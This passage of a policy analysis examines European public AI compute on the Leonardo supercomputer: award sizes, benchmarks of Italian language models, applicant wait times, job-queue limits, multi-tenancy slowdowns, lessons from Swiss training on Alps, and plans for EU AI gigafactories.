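If the awards are in node hours, Velvet alone would have needed more than half of the Booster for three months, but EuroHPC JU controls at most half. Minerva 2 started in the same month and, if it had used its hours evenly, would have brought the total to about three quarters of the machine. If the awards are in GPU hours, both fit easily within the EU's share.

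EngGPT2 provides another check on the unit. If Engineering had 300,000 GPU hours, the model used about five sixths of them, as expected for a well-planned project. Using 300,000 node hours would have required running 205 nodes for the entire two months, but the largest run in the paper used 128.

The Commission's award was in node hours, the unit set by the 2024 call. The newer access modes for companies count in GPU hours, but EuroHPC JU may have kept the node-hour label on its web pages. This is an inference, because none of the pages explains the unit. Engineering's award was probably 1.5 times as large as the one to the Commission's translators (300,000 GPU hours against 200,000), not six times as the listed figures suggest.

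Even in GPU hours, the Minerva and Velvet awards exceed the limit of 2.4 million that the Czech slides gave for Large Scale access in late 2025. So does the joint award of 3 million GPU hours that Unbabel announced. The limit may have been higher earlier in the year, or EuroHPC JU may have made exceptions. Spread evenly, the Minerva 2 award would keep about 800 GPUs running around the clock for a year, and the Velvet award would keep about 1,800 running for three months.

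### Open image-text models from Jülich and LAION

Work by researchers from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany and LAION, a non-profit that publishes open AI datasets and models, gives an idea of what an academic group might do with an Extreme Scale award. It is unclear how much of this work, if any, ran on Leonardo, because the team used A100s, which are in both Leonardo and JUWELS, a supercomputer at Jülich.

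*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training models on images and their captions. CLIP models learn to match each image with the right caption, while MaMMUT models also learn to write captions. The team trained both in up to 15 sizes and on up to 11 amounts of data, then fitted curves to predict how the error rate would fall with more computing.

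CLIP performed better than MaMMUT with small compute budgets but worse with large ones. On the main image-recognition test, MaMMUT overtook CLIP at 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP with all three datasets. Comparing only small models would therefore have wrongly suggested that CLIP was the better design for large ones. A simpler training schedule led to the same conclusion with 98% less computing, which is useful for any group with a limited allocation.

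The team then trained a large MaMMUT model on 1,024 A100s. This took 35,300 GPU hours, or about a day and a half if all the chips ran throughout. The model correctly classified 80.3% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test, without having trained on the test's own labelled examples. A CLIP model of the same size, trained on the same data, had scored 79.2%. Based on the curves, the team had expected 82% for MaMMUT, but that figure assumed the training images would not be repeated, and the team had to use the same 1.4 billion images about nine times.

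If the smallest Extreme Scale award were on the Booster, the final model would have used less than a tenth of it. Research like this also needs time for many smaller runs beforehand. The team released all its models, including the intermediate versions, so other groups can check the curves without repeating the training.

### How the Italian models compare

In May 2026, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano published an outside test of EngGPT2, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*. They compared EngGPT2 with four other Italian models, including the 7-billion-parameter Minerva and the 14-billion-parameter Velvet. Both of these models predate the June 2025 awards, so the test did not cover Minerva 2 or the new Velvet models.

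EngGPT2 matched or beat the other Italian models in general knowledge, science questions, mathematics and programming, and it had the best overall result. The exception was ITALIC, a test made up largely of original Italian text, on which Velvet did better.

EngGPT2's result on ITALIC deserves some weight because most Italian benchmarks are machine translations of English ones, which Nissim argues are poor measures of a model's command of Italian. EngGPT2 also scored below three foreign models on ITALIC: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. It beat all three in competition mathematics but lost to them in using software tools and handling long texts. Overall, it ranked below Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

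Engineering's own tests, which Ciarfaglia and colleagues ran with the same settings for every model, show a similar pattern. All scores are percentages.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Programming (HumanEval) | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Tool use (BFCL) | Knowledge in Italian (MMLU-IT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 (16B, 3B active) | 57.3 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 48.5 | 65.5 |
| Moonlight (16B, 3B active) | 47.1 | 77.4 | 20.0 | 42.2 | 49.2 |
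| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3 | 73.8 | 10.0 | 28.9 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.2 | Not given | 0.0 | 46.3 | 67.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.6 | Not given | 33.3 | 52.2 | 68.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (21B, 3.6B active) | 75.2 | 94.5 | 80.0 | 60.9 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.3 | 97.0 | 83.3 | 74.3 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-30B (30B, 3B active) | 78.6 | 96.3 | 86.7 | 74.1 | 81.5 |

EngGPT2 outscored the smaller models in mathematics partly because it reasons step by step before it answers, which Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 were not designed to do. The test also counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right. In Italian, EngGPT2 scored slightly below Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 Google model with no particular focus on the language.

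In its own tests, Engineering found its model worse at programming and better at using tools than Moonlight, a Chinese model of almost exactly the same design and size. Sassella and colleagues found the opposite on both counts. Small differences between models probably depend too much on the test setup to mean anything.

EngGPT2 and Qwen3-30B both use about 3 billion parameters per token, but Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B on 36 trillion tokens, more than 14 times as many as Engineering used for EngGPT2. At EngGPT2's utilisation, pre-training on that much text would take about 2.7 million A100 hours. This is eleven times what Engineering used, but well under half of Minerva 2's award, if that award is in GPU hours.

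## Whether allocation is fast and large enough for frontier training

Even with all of Leonardo to itself, a company would have far too little computing power for frontier-scale training, which uses about as much computing as the strongest models of the day. Awards are often large enough for smaller models, and the complaints are more about the application process and sharing a scientific machine with other users. It is hard to establish how long applicants wait, because EuroHPC JU publishes target times but apparently not the actual ones.

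### How long applicants wait

In October 2025 the entrepreneur Pieter Levels tried to get a GPU through the AI Factories. Levels expected to sign up, perhaps pay a subsidised rate, and log in as with a commercial cloud. Instead, Levels recounts in *EU AI factories require proposal calls and endless ethical questionnaires* (2025), the website led to a list of calls for proposals and then to many pages of ethics questions, including one about "Respect for Human Agency". The post is good evidence of what the application form involves, but it ends before any decision on Levels's application, so it doesn't show how long applicants wait.

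*Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (Króliński and Lemke, 2026) reports similar worries in Poland, based on interviews with ten organisations, including five AI startups working in health, space and defence. Half of the organisations mentioned bureaucracy as a possible barrier, and one startup wanted a decision within two to four weeks. Neither of Poland's two AI Factories was running yet, so the interviewees were mostly describing what they expected.

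EuroHPC JU's targets of 2 to 10 working days for companies are already better than what that startup asked for. EuroHPC JU (2025) describes the new process as faster, simpler and adapted to industry. But Cyfronet, which hosts one of the Polish AI Factories, told Króliński and Lemke that customers who want to pay by credit card and start at once are better off with a commercial cloud. So there is not much disagreement on Levels's main point.

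At least one user found even the older system quick. In a reader comment on Air Street Press, a doctoral researcher who had used LUMI since 2023 said they did the paperwork in a couple of hours and received 200,000 GPU hours within two weeks. The fixed award on Leonardo in 2024 was the same size but took at least six weeks to start. The commenter is anonymous and does not name the access mode, so their experience may not be typical.

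There seem to be no public figures on waiting times or refusals. *EuroHPC AI Factories* (Axner, 2026) reports that EuroHPC JU had awarded 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects since December 2021, an average of about 62,000 each. This total covers all fields, not just AI, and excludes unsuccessful applicants. Official audit findings also give little information about how long a startup waits for GPUs. In 2024, the European Court of Auditors criticised the EU's AI investment for outdated targets and poor coordination, according to heise online's *EU Court of Auditors*. A year later, it approved the 2024 accounts of EuroHPC JU and the EU's other joint undertakings, according to ERA Portal Austria's *ECA report gives green light to Joint Undertakings* (2025).

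Quick approval does not guarantee that a developer can start soon. Tilde, for example, was still waiting for GPUs on LUMI months after winning its prize. The most useful figure would therefore be the typical time from application to first large job.

### How far Leonardo is from the frontier

The Economist's *Europe wants startups to do AI with supercomputers* (2024) contrasted America's many clusters of more than 20,000 top-end AI chips with Europe, where a cluster of 1,000 processors counted as big. Bruegel's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier* (2024), a policy brief from a Brussels think tank, put the EuroHPC machines at no more than a few thousand Nvidia GPUs each, against a reported 600,000 at Meta's most advanced centre. Both understate Leonardo's size, since it already had 13,824 GPUs, but the gap is still very large.

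The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. At the A100's peak of 312 trillion operations a second, the whole Booster does about 4.3 × 10^18. At EngGPT2's 21% utilisation, it would need

10^25 ÷ (13,824 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.21) ≈ 11 million seconds,

or about 128 days. At 40% it would need 67 days. No applicant gets the whole machine, however, and the time grows quickly with a smaller share.

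| Share of the Booster | GPUs | Time to 10^25 FLOP at 21% | Time at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine | 13,824 | 128 days | 67 days |
| The EU's half | 6,912 | 256 days | 134 days |
| Largest job under CINECA's normal limits | 1,024 | 4.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 2.4 million GPU hours spread over a year, renewed every year | 274 | 17.7 years | 9.3 years |

The run would take 42 million GPU hours at 21% utilisation or 22 million at 40%. The late-2025 maximum for Large Scale access, 2.4 million GPU hours, would cover 6% to 11% of that. At 21% utilisation, the run would use more than the 33 million GPU hours that all AI projects together could get from the EU's share of Leonardo in a year. Even EUROPA's prize, on the most generous reading, comes to only about 9 × 10^24 FLOP on Leonardo and JUPITER combined.

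Frontier models now take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released that July, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the threshold. A training run of that size would take the whole of Leonardo over nine years at 40% utilisation and more than 17 years at 21%.

Leonardo draws roughly 6 megawatts of electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of IT power, nearly 160 times as much. The gap in computing power is probably wider, since newer chips do more work per watt than Leonardo's A100s.

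Pooling Europe's EuroHPC machines would still provide fewer processors than the next frontier models are expected to need. Axner counts 30,324 GPUs in the EuroHPC systems then running and another 27,104 in three systems still to come, including JUPITER, for a total of about 57,000. A text from the Council of the EU (2025) describes AI Factories with up to 25,000 advanced processors as suited to "mainly middle-range AI models". According to the same text, the next frontier models are expected to need facilities at least three to four times as large, which means 75,000 to 100,000 processors at a single site.

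### Whether smaller models are the right target

Defenders of the calls usually say that they are for smaller models, often specialised or multilingual, and that the time is free. The five startups that Króliński and Lemke interviewed fit this description. None described its core work as centred on large language models, but four wanted public computing mainly for training. All five named the cost of computing as an important constraint.

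Free GPU time is worth a lot to such companies. Cyfronet compares its offer to venture capital, except that the AI Factory takes no stake in the company. At the €2 per GPU hour that Engineering assumed for EngGPT2, a full Fast Lane award of 50,000 hours is worth €100,000, and 2.4 million hours are worth €4.8 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost €45 million to €85 million at the same price.

Bruegel agrees that Europe should build models below the frontier, which need far less computing and can still raise productivity. But it argues that the market for specialised models is already very competitive and needs no subsidy. If so, free hours on Leonardo may support work that companies would have done anyway.

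This objection seems stronger for some projects than others. A company adapting an existing model for its own customers could often rent the GPUs. Public money is easier to justify for models in small languages, because the market is small and large developers have less reason to care about quality in those languages. In Latvian, for example, TildeOpen did far better than Gemma 2. Bruegel's argument is therefore more a reason to choose projects carefully than to close the calls. It is not clear that the light selection in the company modes is enough to do this.

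### Queues and job limits

A company that rents a cluster can usually run one job on it for as long as it pays. On Leonardo, users put their jobs in a queue, and scheduling software starts each one when enough nodes are free. The user guide, CINECA's *Leonardo*, lists these limits for the Booster:

| Type of job | Maximum size | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 8 nodes (32 GPUs) | 30 minutes |
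| Ordinary | 64 nodes (256 GPUs) | 24 hours |
| Large | 256 nodes (1,024 GPUs) | 24 hours |
| Long | 8 nodes (32 GPUs) per project | 4 days |

Teams can work around the 24-hour job limit by saving the model's state regularly, as they would anyway in case of a crash, and starting the next job from the last save. EngGPT2's 23 days of pre-training would have taken at least 23 such jobs in a row. Waiting in the queue uses none of a project's GPU hours, but it delays the work, and an award expires on a fixed date.

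Large jobs get priority over ordinary ones, but CINECA told users in an undated notice that misuse of the debugging queue and another short queue had strained the scheduler and delayed the start of large jobs. It responded by tightening the limits on the short queues.

The limit on job size matters more for big models. The normal maximum of 1,024 GPUs is about 7% of the Booster, which was enough for EngGPT2, since it never used more than 512. If the Velvet award was in GPU hours, it would have required about 1,800 GPUs at a time, so Almawave would have needed several simultaneous jobs or special permission. CINECA does make exceptions, at least for short tests. One research team reserved 1,860 GPUs for an experiment on how training jobs slow each other down.

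The limits also rule out running a finished model as a public service, which needs machines that run continuously. Startups that train a model on Leonardo have to take it elsewhere for this. Bruegel asked in 2024 whether startups would get guaranteed computing to run their models after training. One Polish startup told Króliński and Lemke that running a model for a year or two costs more than training it, and four of the ten interviewees wanted public systems to be compatible with commercial clouds so that moving would be easy.

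### What sharing does to a training run

The GPUs in a large training run constantly exchange results, and on a shared machine this traffic competes with other users' traffic. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026), by the team that reserved the 1,860 GPUs, measures the effect on Leonardo, JUPITER, LUMI, the Swiss machine Alps and two smaller systems. The team wrote a program that sends the same messages as real training but replaces the calculations with pauses of the right length. They ran each job alone and then alongside others, using reserved nodes and, on the supercomputers, also the ordinary queue.

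Leonardo generally had less network congestion than JUPITER because its older GPUs take longer over each calculation, which gives the network more time to move data. JUPITER still trained about twice as fast with the same number of GPUs.

The main exception on Leonardo was mixture-of-experts training on about 1,000 GPUs through the ordinary queue, where the average slowdown reached 65%. At that rate, a run that takes 100 days on a quiet network would take 165 and use 65% more of its allocation. The scheduler had scattered these jobs over more than ten of Leonardo's node groups. Raffi and colleagues saw no such slowdown when a job stayed within three groups. A full group on the Booster has 720 GPUs, so even the largest normal job would fit into two groups if CINECA kept the space free.

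This weakness is important because EngGPT2, the planned Velvet models and Minerva 2 all use mixtures of experts. EngGPT2 was probably less affected than the test jobs because its experts were mostly kept within one node, while the test jobs spread theirs over eight GPUs and therefore at least two nodes.

Some small jobs did much worse. When eight GPUs were in different groups, some runs of a simple method that copies the whole model to every GPU were up to 106 times slower. This method was erratic on most of the machines, partly because the communication software was unstable, so the figure reflects an outlier rather than a typical result.

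The test may also exaggerate the problem. On one LUMI node, real training software took about 2.5 times as long as the test program, mostly because it does extra work that the test's pauses leave out. If real jobs spend more of their time calculating, they should be less sensitive to the network.

Most of the methods that developers use for large models kept 80% to 95% of their efficiency as Raffi and colleagues added GPUs, although efficiency on JUPITER sometimes dropped to about 75%. These measurements don't support Bruegel's earlier, sweeping claim that the design of EuroHPC's machines makes them unsuitable for training general-purpose models. Leonardo can train large models, but it is slow by current standards, and its normal rules suit many medium-sized jobs better than one huge one.

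### What it took to adapt Alps

Switzerland has used Alps, a public scientific machine, to train a much larger model than any known to have come from Leonardo. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the model, Apertus, in September 2025, and its largest version has 70 billion parameters. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, report that the main run took about three months and more than 6 million GPU hours, on up to 4,096 GPUs at a time. Those 4,096 GPUs are 38% of Alps's main GPU section and four times the number in the largest normal job on Leonardo.

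After tuning, each GPU processed about 723 tokens a second, which by the usual formula is about 31% of the chip's peak speed. At that rate, 6 million GPU hours would provide about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly two thirds of the AI Act's threshold. The same amount of computation on Leonardo, at EngGPT2's utilisation, would take about 28 million GPU hours, or three years with 1,024 GPUs.

Getting there took months of work on nearly every layer of the system:

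- **Storage.** Other users' work on the shared disks made the training speed fluctuate, so the team moved the 63 terabytes of training data to faster solid-state storage.
- **Drivers.** A bug in the Linux kernel, which the graphics driver could trigger, kept crashing nodes during long runs. The engineers patched the driver to avoid it. Another fault left cached files in GPU memory, and jobs ran out of space.
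- **Network.** Control messages got stuck behind other traffic when the network was busy. The team traced this to a communication library and helped to fix it.
- **Scheduling.** The centre gave the project special priority, longer job limits and extra nodes. Each job saved its state shortly before its time ran out, and the next one took over automatically.

Preparing the project's training text slowed the shared storage for everyone. Checks on which websites had opted out of AI training generated so much traffic that internet providers took it for an attack.

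Many of these problems were specific to Alps, but most of the solutions needed staff with control over the whole machine. An outside company with a Large Scale award can rewrite its own training code, but it can't replace the drivers or move other users off the network. The Swiss centre also had the backing of a national programme and could treat Apertus as a flagship. CINECA serves many AI projects at once under the EuroHPC calls, and giving one of them 38% of the Booster would use up more than three quarters of the EU's half.

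### New machines and the gigafactories

The reply to complaints about both size and fit is that better hardware is coming. LISA is already in place at Bologna, but its 1,328 GPUs add less than a tenth to Leonardo's GPU count. It is unclear whether the larger AI-optimised system planned for IT4LIA in 2026 is running yet. Stoehr had given the middle or end of that year as the timing for the new AI Factory machines in general.

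Other sites are further behind. EuroHPC JU awarded a €387.8 million contract for LUMI-AI, the successor to LUMI, only in August 2026 (Helenius, 2026, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). EuroHPC JU announced in November that Alice Recoque, Europe's second exascale machine, should arrive in 2027. These machines will ease the pressure on Leonardo, but the Council considers machines of this class suitable for middle-range models.

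For frontier training, the EU is counting on AI gigafactories, much larger centres that companies and governments would pay for together. The call for seven of them opened on 30 July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Króliński and Lemke cite press reports of a plan for four sites with around 75,000 GPUs each and three with around 100,000 each. If the chips were only as fast as JUPITER's, a 75,000-GPU site could do 10^25 FLOP in about four days at 40% utilisation. Matching Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute would take six and a half months.

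Funding for the planned AI gigafactories is uncertain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites the Commission's estimate of at least €4 billion to €5 billion per site, so seven would cost at least €28 billion. The EU hopes for more than €10 billion from public budgets and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) reports that only about €1 billion of this was committed when the call opened.

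The gigafactory timetable has slipped repeatedly, and by mid-2026 Króliński and Lemke did not expect winners to be selected before the last quarter of the year. The winners will then have to find sites, power and chips. It is also unclear how much of the capacity will go to training, because the EU's revised rules define a gigafactory as a place for running very large models as well as developing them.
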